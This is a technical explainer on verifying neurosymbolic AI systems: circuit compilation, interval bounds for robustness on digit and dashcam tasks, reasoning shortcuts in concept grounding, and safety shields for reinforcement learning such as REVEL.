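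### Compiling a formula into a circuit

Listing all models of a large formula is impractical because each new variable doubles the number of assignments. Knowledge compilation does most of the work in advance by rewriting the formula once into a form whose models are easy to count. The system then reuses this form for every image.

The compiler must rewrite the formula so that every "and" can become a multiplication and every "or" an addition. Most formulas don't allow this as people write them. For example, "red light or car in front" would become 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is too high to be a probability because the case with both a red light and a car is counted twice. The compiler can rewrite it as "red light, or no red light and a car in front". These two alternatives exclude each other, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The parts joined by "and" must also share no variables, so that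 their probabilities can be multiplied.

For the driving rule, the compiled formula is "brake, or accelerate and no red light and no car in front". As arithmetic, this becomes:

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

With the numbers above, p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724, the same as the sum over five models.

Compilation can take too long or produce an enormous circuit. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a formula. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) reports that even approximating the count with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

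The compiler can also have bugs, and a proof about the wrong circuit would not verify the rule. *XLOG* (2026), a system that runs neurosymbolic programs on graphics processors, checks for this by using a solver to search for an assignment on which the formula and the circuit give different results. If none exists, the two are equivalent. The check does not cover the earlier steps that produced the formula from the user's program.

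### Passing ranges through the circuit

A verifier has to consider every image within ε of a given photograph, so each concept has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the outputs of the two networks and export everything as one file in ONNX, the usual format for neural networks. An existing verifier can then treat the system as a single network and propagate bounds from the pixels to p. They count a photograph as robust if the lower bound on p is above 0.5.

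Suppose small changes to an image can move "brake" between 0.6 and 0.8, "accelerate" between 0.2 and 0.4, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic gives:

- 1 − red light lies in [0.3, 0.5], and 1 − car in front lies in [0.1, 0.3].
- Their product lies in [0.03, 0.15].
- Multiplying by "accelerate" gives [0.006, 0.06].
- Adding "brake" gives [0.606, 0.86].

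The lower bound is above 0.5, so the photograph is robust. However, the interval is wider than it should be, because its lower end combines a "brake" probability of 0.6 with an "accelerate" probability of 0.2, and the two must add up to 1. Setting "accelerate" to 1 − "brake" gives the exact range, [0.612, 0.83].

In this case an engineer could get the exact range for free by writing the circuit differently. Since only the first part of the rule can fail, p is also 1 minus the probability of accelerating despite a red light or a car:

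p = 1 − accelerate × [1 − (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)]

The expression in square brackets lies in [0.85, 0.97], and its product with "accelerate" lies in [0.17, 0.388]. Therefore p lies in [0.612, 0.83]. The two formulas are equivalent for any single image, but interval arithmetic works better on the second because "brake" no longer appears.

Larger circuits can't always avoid repeating an input. For example, suppose two lanes are blocked with probabilities u and v, each between 0.4 and 0.6. The circuit computes the probability that exactly one is blocked as u × (1 − v) + v × (1 − u). Each product lies in [0.16, 0.36], so interval arithmetic gives [0.32, 0.72], but the exact range is [0.48, 0.52].

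### Why exact bounds are hard

The exact range in the lane example is easy to find because the output of these circuits is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed. A linear function on an interval reaches its maximum and minimum at the endpoints, so the maximum and minimum over all the ranges occur at corners, where every probability is at the top or bottom of its range. There are 2ⁿ corners for n variables, so two variables have four.

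Without a compiled circuit, each corner also requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In NP^#P, checking a solution may also use a subroutine that solves #P counting problems, so the class probably contains much harder problems than NP does.

A special case shows why a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. The number of corners alone doesn't prove this, since an algorithm might skip most of them. Suppose the probabilities of some concepts can range from 0 to 1 and the others are fixed at 0.5. Each corner then sets every concept in the first group to true or false, and the probability of the formula is the fraction of settings of the second group that satisfy it. The upper bound exceeds 0.5 exactly when some setting of the first group satisfies the formula for more than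 half the settings of the second. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP^PP-complete problem, which means that every problem in NP^PP reduces to it. NP^PP and NP^#P are the same class. The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, calls a decision version of the core computation NP^PP-complete.

Once the formula is compiled into a circuit, later checks need no counting, because evaluating a corner takes only one pass through it. Searching over the corners is still NP-hard. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass in total, but it gives looser bounds.

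### Digit addition

Manginas and colleagues measured this trade-off on digit addition, where adding digits enlarges the logic but leaves the network unchanged. Their network read single digits with 98% accuracy. They trained it directly on labelled digits, so the experiment tests DeepProbLog's architecture but not its training method.

They compared two methods on the complete system. Their own passes intervals through both the network and the circuit. The hybrid method uses intervals for the network, and then has Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, find the exact bounds of the circuit. At ε = 0.001, the results were:

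| Digits | Robust, intervals throughout | Robust, hybrid | Average bounds on the correct sum, intervals throughout | Average bounds on the correct sum, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 |

Robustness falls with more digits under both methods, mostly because every digit has to pass, not because the circuit's bounds are loose. If each digit had an independent 95.2% chance of passing, the expected robustness would be 90.6% for two digits and 78.1% for five, very close to the hybrid's results. Using intervals in the circuit accounts for the difference between the two methods, which is negligible up to four digits and 1.6 percentage points at five.

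The hybrid method's running time grew much faster. Within the 72-hour limit for each experiment, it verified no five- or six-digit instances at ε = 0.01 and fewer than 5% of the six-digit instances at ε = 0.001. The interval method finished every experiment on one thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024. With five digits, the circuit has 50 inputs and therefore about 10¹⁵ corners. Gurobi does not have to visit them all, but their number helps explain why it was slow.

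Manginas and colleagues also compared their method with Marabou, the solver behind NSV and Vehicle. Marabou didn't support softmax and some other operations in the full system, so they gave it only the digit network. It took an average of 314 seconds per image, several orders of magnitude longer than the interval method needed for the whole system. Runtime alone understates Marabou's performance, since Marabou determines whether an image is robust, while the interval method may fail to find a proof. α,β-CROWN would have been a stronger baseline.

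### The driving experiment

The driving images come from ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 dashcam videos with labels for road users, their actions and their locations. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 that obeyed the rule. The car was either moving forward with no red light and no stopped car ahead, or standing still with a red light, a stopped car ahead, or both. This selection makes the task tidier than real driving because it leaves out exceptions to the rule, such as a car that has stopped only for a pedestrian.

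They used 80% of the frames for training and the rest for testing. Each image has 240 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 values, compared with at most 784 in the NSV experiments. The object detector and the action selector are convolutional networks with six layers each, and were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on the test frames. Checking one frame took about 0.09 seconds at every ε. The percentages that Manginas and colleagues report correspond to the following numbers out of 628 test frames:

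| ε | Robust | Frames | ε in grey levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 608 | 0.003 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 582 | 0.013 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 519 | 0.026 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 39 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0 | 0.26 |

The paper does not state the scale of the pixel values. Values from 0 to 1 are common, and *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the Vehicle language, assumes them. On this scale, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the largest ε in the table is about a quarter of a level. If the networks receive ordinary digital images without further processing, no other such image lies within ε of a test frame. On a scale from 0 to 255, or from −1 to 1, ε would be an even smaller fraction of a grey level.

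The experiment therefore shows that the method can process realistic images quickly, but the proofs have little practical value because they don't cover even a slightly brighter version of the same frame, let alone rain or a different viewing angle.

The failures at larger ε are harder to interpret. The method is incomplete, so 0% at ε = 0.001 may reflect loose bounds rather than changes that would make the car break the rule. An adversarial attack on the same frames could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. Almost all of the looseness must come from the networks, since the circuit is tiny and, according to the paper, replacing its interval bounds with exact ones made almost no difference.

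### What the 0.5 threshold allows

A frame can also pass with a probability above 0.5 when the more probable action is likely to break the rule. Suppose the action selector gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6 and "brake" 0.4, while the detector gives a red light a probability of 0.8 and another car 0. The probability that the rule holds is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the frame passes. But if the car takes the more probable action, it accelerates towards what its detector classifies as a red light.

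A threshold of 0.75 would rule this out. If "accelerate" and "red light" both had a probability of at least 0.5, the probability of breaking the rule would be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of obeying it would be at most 0.75. The same holds for a car in front. Engineers could use this threshold without modifying the verifier, though fewer frames would pass.

As with the stop-sign rule, a red light that the detector misses does not constrain the car, so robustly missing the light counts as a success. Xie and colleagues checked their rule over all possible images, but only for tiny networks, while Manginas and colleagues checked larger networks on images very close to individual photographs.

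### Tighter bounds

To verify 82.64% of the frames at one full grey level, the method would have to tolerate changes about 39 times as large as 0.0001. The plain intervals that Manginas and colleagues used leave room for improvement. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a paper on verifying a communication system, ranks them as the fastest but loosest of the main methods. DeepPoly uses linear formulas, and α-CROWN also adjusts their slopes to each problem, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the incomplete methods.

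Linear formulas could also make better use of the combined file, because they can express "brake" and "accelerate" in terms of the same pixels and so can retain some of the connection between them. With plain intervals, bounding the networks and the circuit together gives the same result as bounding them one after the other.

In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari and colleagues (2025) tightened linear bounds further by accepting at least 99% confidence instead of certainty. On standard verification problems, they certified changes up to 3.31 times larger than related methods did. An equal gain on the driving networks would raise the certified change from 0.0001 to about 0.00033, still less than a tenth of a grey level.

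Branch and bound could tighten the bounds computed through the circuit. In the lane example, splitting the range of u in half narrows the result from [0.32, 0.72] to [0.36, 0.66], and further splits bring it closer to the exact range. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) use the method to refine bounds on probabilities step by step in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Like Morettin and colleagues, however, they study a different problem, in which the inputs are randomly distributed.

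When a formula is too large to compile exactly, two simpler circuits can be compiled to give lower and upper bounds on its probability. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* uses such pairs to train networks. They could also be useful for verification, because if the lower bound stays above the threshold for every permitted image, so does the true probability.

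The largest gains would probably come from training the networks to be easier to verify, which Manginas and colleagues expect would substantially increase the size of the changes their method can handle. CIFAR-10 networks trained this way for VNN-COMP have certificates for changes of two full grey levels, though on far smaller images.

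## The driving model that takes pedestrians for red lights

Manginas and colleagues could rely on their digit concepts because they had trained the network on labelled digits. Developers often have labels only for the final answer, such as the sum of two digits or whether the car should stop, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The rules must then determine what the concepts mean, but they often allow more than one meaning.

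Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Their main example is a split system like the one in the braking car. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still acts correctly in every case, so training on stop and go labels does not correct the mistake. This wrong grounding is called a reasoning shortcut. More data of the same kind would not help, because the network's outputs still lead to the correct labels even when the training set contains every combination of pedestrians and red lights.

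The mistake matters once someone reuses the network under another rule. An autonomous ambulance, for example, may cross red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way:

| In the image | Concepts the network outputs | Normal action | Correct action in an emergency | Actual action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
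| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though the new rule is right and the logical component applies it correctly.

### Sixty ways to read four digits

In digit addition, the labels may reveal little about the individual digits. Suppose the training set contains only two examples, one with images of a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and one with images of a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. The network reads each image separately, so its grounding assigns one digit to each of the four shapes.

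Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six add up to 5. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 assignments that fit both labels, and the labels give no way to tell the intended one from the other 59. For example, a network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Its sums would be 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, both correct.

### Counting shortcuts

The general definition works in the same way. Let g be the true concepts in an image and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. If the network treats all images with the same true concepts alike, its grounding is a map α from true concepts to predicted ones. The map fits the training data if:

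β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable maps that meet this condition, minus 1 for the intended map, α(g) = g.

The two concepts in the driving example, pedestrian and red light, have four combinations. The car may go only when neither is present, so the network must map that combination to itself. The other three all make the car stop, so the network can map each of them to any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations with the same answer multiply the number of maps by Mᴹ if the training data is complete and the network can learn any map. Under 15 of the 26 shortcuts, an ambulance in an emergency would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian ahead. Others are less dangerous and only report a red light behind a pedestrian when there is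 none.

The formula also contains the four causes of shortcuts, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) identified in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The digit example illustrates each of them:

- **Knowledge.** Shortcuts arise when the rule gives the same answer for several combinations of concepts. If the labels included the product of each pair as well as the sum, only 4 of the 60 assignments would fit. The 2026 overview counts only the intended one, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product.
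- **Training data.** Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leave only the intended assignment. The first forces the network to read a 5 as 5, and the other digits follow.
- **Learnable functions.** A network that receives both images at once can read the same 5 differently depending on its neighbour. With all four examples, 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 readings would then fit, compared with one for a network that reads each image separately.
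- **Training objective.** If training also penalises the network for giving two different digits the same name, 36 of the original 60 assignments remain.

Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, so Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) included a counting tool, countrss, in rsbench, the benchmark suite described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The tool writes the condition on α as a logical formula and passes it to a model counter, so engineers can check a task before training. For the "and" of three bits, 6 maps fit a complete training set, including the intended one. For "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of the bits are 1, 24 maps fit a complete training set and 192 fit a single training example.

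The tool considers only some maps, because counting them all would be far too slow, and it can't handle the suite's real driving dataset. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, a 2026 paper by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Checking that a given wrong map fits is easy, but showing that no wrong map fits can take exponential time. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

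### When shortcuts provably vanish

A count of zero can guarantee correct concepts. A theorem from 2025, which Marconato and colleagues restate in their overview, covers any model that fits the labels perfectly, under three conditions:

- Each image has one definite set of true concepts.
- Each combination of concepts leads to one answer.
- Dividing probability between two combinations with different answers makes the model less certain of its answer.

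DeepProbLog, the probabilistic logic system from the previous section, meets the third condition. If it gives half its probability to the digit pair (0, 1) and half to (0, 2), the sums 1 and 2 get 0.5 each, so the model cannot fit a definite label by splitting its probability between pairs with different sums. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, which real training only approaches.

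A 2023 result by Wang and colleagues allows for some error. It applies when one network reads k items separately and the rule gives a different answer for k copies of each possible item. Full digit addition qualifies, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The concept error is then at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error, as the label error approaches zero. For two digits, reducing the label error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the concept error by a factor of 10. "Exclusive or" of two bits does not qualify, because it gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a network can swap the two symbols and still get every answer right. The theorem does not cover the driving rule, because pedestrians and red lights are different kinds of concept and the network does not read them as separate items.

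### Measured accuracy of answers and concepts

Label accuracy is a poor guide to concept accuracy in trained models too. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The first six rows come from Bortolotti and colleagues and the last from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. Both teams trained these models on final answers only and averaged the scores over ten runs.

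| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 |
| Adding even or odd digits | Logic tensor network | 66 | 5 |
| Comparing patterns of coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 |
| Comparing patterns of coloured shapes | Logic tensor network | 77 | 35 |
| Driving, computer-generated images | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 |
| Driving, computer-generated images | Logic tensor network | 82 | 46 |
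| Driving, real dashcam images | DeepProbLog | 71 | 39 |

The first task is designed to allow shortcuts. Each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, so a network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get the sums right, for example because 4 + 8 = 3 + 9. The driving tasks are more realistic. Their real images come from BDD-OIA, a dataset with about 16,000 training frames, 21 concepts and four possible actions.

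Bortolotti and colleagues also ran the ambulance test on the computer-generated images. When they replaced the traffic rules with the emergency version, DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 80 to 62. Some of that drop may come from ordinary detection errors that matter more under the new rules. The comparison did not include a DeepProbLog model with correct concepts, which would have separated the effect of these errors from the effect of wrong concepts.

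The number of possible shortcuts does not predict how many a trained model will have. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on several digit-arithmetic tasks and found 94 test cases in which the model got the answer right but misread the digits. All 94 were products equal to 0. When one digit is 0, the label is 0 whatever the other digit is. When Xu changed the rule to give 7 the role of 0, all the errors shifted to 7. Twelve other answers were ambiguous in theory but produced no errors. Xu estimated that random misreadings alone would cause about 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed, so perhaps two thirds of the 94 are ordinary mistakes that happened not to affect the product.

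### What shortcuts damage and what they leave intact

Shortcuts do not make a model's answers less accurate on data like its training data. The model also still follows the rules, as long as they are checked against its own symbols. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts its concepts under the rules, whatever those concepts mean. Someone who only needs a correct stop or go decision under a fixed rule could therefore accept a model with shortcuts.

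The confusion makes the model's explanations wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its record shows a red light, so an engineer who investigates the stop will look for a fault in the wrong place. The confusion also causes problems when the model is reused, as the ambulance example shows. Further training can spread it to new concepts. If developers add the concept "stop sign" and a rule to stop for it, the network may learn to treat stop signs as another kind of red light.

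How this confusion affects verification depends on the property being verified. A proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" or "red light" is true still protects real pedestrians if the network reliably detects them as one or the other, because the rule treats the two alike. A proof that the ambulance never goes when "pedestrian" is true protects nobody if the network never outputs "pedestrian", because the property then holds trivially. Both proofs are correct about the symbols, and the verifier cannot determine which one protects real pedestrians.

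The specification networks of Xie and colleagues can introduce the same fault. Suppose a supplier takes the stop-sign detector g from a system trained only on braking decisions. That system may have learned to report stop signs as red lights. If so, g rarely outputs "yes", and a proof of the stop-sign rule would cover few actual stop signs. A buyer could discover this by testing g on labelled pictures of stop signs, but not from the original system's braking record.

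### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy addresses one of the four causes, and the most reliable ones need extra labels. The digit column below shows how many of the 60 assignments remain. The measurements are concept scores for DeepProbLog from the 2023 paper.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Digit assignments left | Concept score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label concepts, here a 5 and a 3 | 1 | 39.4 → 60.5, real driving |
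| Extra task | A second answer for each example, here the product | 4 | 0.0 → 99.8, sums and products |
| Reconstruction | A second network and harder training | 36 | 0.1 → 0.1, even or odd digits |
| Ensemble | Several concept extractors, usually 5 to 10 | 60 | Not measured there; marks doubtful concepts |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. On the dashcam images, they lowered the action score slightly, from 71.4 to 68.2. A network trained on concept labels alone reached a concept score of 60.3, so the remaining errors probably come more from difficult images and poor labels than from shortcuts. For example, annotators had marked the concepts relevant to left turns as absent in many images where they were present.

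A few labels may not be enough. With partial labels alone, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even and odd digits was 0.1. It rose to 88.0 when Marconato and colleagues also rewarded the network for using all the digits about equally often, and to 96.2 when they added reconstruction. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others.

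In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) try to make better use of each label. Their network compares a new image with a few labelled examples of each concept and picks the closest match. If the concepts form well-separated groups in the network's internal representation, this approach removes as many shortcuts as full labelling. But according to the 2026 overview, neither method has eliminated shortcuts on the real driving images.

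An extra task works only if it distinguishes the right concepts. In the digit example, labels for whether the first digit is larger than the second would leave 15 assignments, compared with 4 for the product. For the car, a good extra task is the ambulance's emergency rule, which is to stop only for pedestrians. If developers train on both rules at once, a red light without a pedestrian is the only case where the car should stop under the normal rule and go under the emergency rule, so the 27 maps shrink to 4. The three remaining shortcuts confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which is harmless under both rules. The developers would need stop and go labels for emergencies, but no pedestrian labels.

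An extra rule is sometimes enough to prevent this confusion. A traffic light is never red and green at once, so developers can forbid that combination. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights then breaks the new rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. Adding the rule takes almost no effort, but the training data must include such images and an expert must notice that the rule would be useful. An extra rule can't help with addition, where the rule is already complete.

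Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network is trained to redraw the image from the extracted concepts, which is hard if the extractor assigns a 2 and a 5 to the same concept. But if the extractor consistently swaps two digits, the second network can still redraw both, which is why 36 assignments remain. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw than digits. The second network would need information about which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and that usually requires labelled boxes or outlines.

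Restricting what the network can learn is very effective when the input divides into natural parts. On digit addition with every pair in the training data, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models that processed both digits together learned a shortcut, while none of those that processed them separately did. In the driving example, the intended map would also be the only one left if "pedestrian" could depend only on people and "red light" only on lights. But the people and lights would have to be located first, so the developers would again need an object detector, which usually requires labelled objects for training.

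Ensembles can help reveal shortcuts, but they don't remove them. The method BEARS trains several concept extractors on the same answers and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all of them recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain values for pedestrians and red lights and a confident value for green lights. People can then distrust the uncertain concepts or label those first. Agreement between extractors is less informative than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

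A single ordinary extractor can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it treats the concepts as independent. Suppose that, for an image of a pedestrian, it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. The probability that neither is present, and so that the car goes, is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the ensemble, every member gives stopping a probability of 1, so the average is also 1. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets a similar effect from one diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and so can make one depend on another. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues cite, it matched or beat BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy under changed conditions.

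Remedies that don't use concept labels need another source for the missing information. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about how concepts are related, and finds that this knowledge helps only where it resolves an ambiguity the answers leave open.

### Concepts from foundation models

Foundation models, trained on huge collections of text and images, could supply concepts without anyone labelling them by hand. To match millions of pictures with their captions, a model has to distinguish people from traffic lights, so "pedestrian" already has a meaning before anyone adds driving rules. Marconato and colleagues expect this training to work like a mixture of concept labels and extra tasks.

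In work from 2025, such models misidentified basic visual concepts. In another study, language models that had to invent both the concepts and a program for a task still gave accurate answers with badly grounded symbols. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current error rates are probably lower.

The rsbench results for CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Mangal and colleagues used for their specifications, look worse than they are, because they do not measure how well CLIP itself would recognise a pedestrian if queried directly. A network built on CLIP scored 99 for answers and 32 for concepts on the coloured shapes, and 90 and 43 on the computer-generated driving images. Bortolotti and colleagues trained that network on final answers only, then estimated its concepts from its internal activity with a method that adds noise.

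The source of the concepts also matters. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-RuleNet* that symbols derived only from class names are weakly linked to the images. Their system first collects visual concepts from a sample of training images. A language model then combines them into rules, and a vision model checks how strongly each concept is present in a new image.

If a foundation model supplies the "pedestrian" concept and nobody retrains it on the driving task, its mistakes are ordinary recognition errors, which testers can measure on a labelled sample. If developers then fine-tune it on stop and go decisions alone, the ambiguity returns, because training would not penalise the model if it gradually began to report pedestrians as red lights. Developers would have to repeat the concept test after every round of fine-tuning.

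## A safety shield around a reinforcement learner

Engineers use the methods described so far to examine a network before it goes into service. While the system is running, a shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety specification. It can therefore protect a system whose network nobody has verified.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Over time it learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns a high total reward. The agent tries unsafe actions while learning, and its final policy may still choose some of them.

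### The water tank

In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot water tank and has to keep the heating bill low. It doesn't know how energy use depends on the water level, so it has to learn this. The engineers do know the following:

- The tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow.
- An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing.
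- Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out.
- After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

The specification is in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

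According to the third line, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now.

A program translates these formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how long ago the valve last switched. A second automaton, an abstract model of the tank, lists the levels that can follow each level. This model can be crude, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

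Together, the two automata define a safety game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the model allows, and the controller then picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the specification is ever broken. A state is winning if the controller can play from it without ever losing, whatever the environment does.

The standard way to find the winning states is to start with all states that do not themselves break the specification. The algorithm then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. In whole litres, with safe levels from 1 to 99, it removes these states among others:

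- 1 litre left, and the valve must stay closed for one more second. The tank could then be dry.
- 2 litres left and two more seconds to wait. One second later, the tank could be in the state above.
- 3 litres left and three more seconds to wait, for the same reason.

Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank during the three-second wait before the valve can open again, so the shield forbids it. At 4 litres the shield allows closing, because at least 1 litre will remain after the wait. Opening the valve can add up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can close, so the shield allows opening only up to 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report these same limits. The shield has to plan ahead because at 98 litres it would be too late to undo a bad decision.

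The shield also interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, according to the model, the agent might then be unable to avoid a violation.

### Limiting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy trained without a shield.

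When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the developers can either punish the agent for its original choice or give that choice the reward the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the agent stops choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Computing the tank's shield took less than a second, and shielded agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. These environments are small, and the method depends on keeping the game small. TempestPy, a current Python library for shielding, follows the same approach. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers first drop every feature of the environment that the specification does not mention.

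### REVEL: a shield that improves during training

The water-tank method requires a finite list of actions, but a car can brake with any force within a range. A fixed shield can also be more cautious than necessary. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed both problems with a system called REVEL. Its policy is:

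if every state that could follow f(s) lies in φ, then do f(s); otherwise do g(s).

Here s is the current state and f is a neural network. The shield g is a symbolic controller made of linear formulas, each for its own region of states. The set φ is an inductive invariant. It contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the system can never leave it while g is in control.

For example, in Komendantskaya's car-following case, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared avoids a collision if the gap p exceeds v²/10, where v is the closing speed. Full braking keeps this condition true, so the condition can serve as φ and full braking as g. At v = 10, the gap must stay above 10 metres. Suppose the network chooses to hold this speed for half a second, which shrinks the gap by 5 metres. If the gap starts at 20 metres, 15 would remain and φ would still hold, so the action goes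 ahead. If it starts at 12 metres, only 7 would remain, so the car brakes instead. REVEL replaces curves like v²/10 with straight-line bounds to make the proofs easier.

A person writes the first shield, and training then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** The network f learns to imitate the current shield g.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves f while g and φ stay fixed. Every action is safe, because it either passes the check or comes from g.
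3. **Project.** The program looks for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and is still provably safe. It splits one of the old shield's regions in two, fits a linear formula to each part, and proves safety with interval bounds.

None of these steps requires a proof about the network itself. Avoiding such a proof was essential in 2020, when the best verifiers could not verify a single network from the experiments within half an hour.

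Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They compared it with CPO, which is designed to keep the expected safety cost below a limit, and with DDPG, an ordinary learning method to which they added a penalty for safety violations. The table gives REVEL's training time and the other methods' average number of safety violations per training run. REVEL's proofs rule out violations in all ten tasks.

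| Task | Network updates, minutes | Shield updates, minutes | DDPG violations | CPO violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 32 | 89 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Road | 16 | 157 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 17 | 325 | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Noisy road | 16 | 213 | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 16 | 425 | 107.4 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 72 | 464 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle 2 | 73 | 361 | 96 | 118.6 |
| Pendulum | 22 | 2 | 92.4 | 9,906 |
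| Adaptive cruise control | 18 | 1 | 4 | 673 |
| Car racing | 73 | 265 | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

REVEL matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed earliest. REVEL's car got closer before slowing and still didn't crash, while the cars trained with DDPG and CPO crashed.

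The main drawback was computing time. Shield updates took 87% of the training time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, which have simple safety properties.

### Output layers and training penalties

A classifier can also break rules, for instance by labelling someone as both a pedestrian and a cyclist. One remedy is to penalise violations during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) proposed a widely used penalty, the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. This probability is a weighted model count, like the one for the driving rule.

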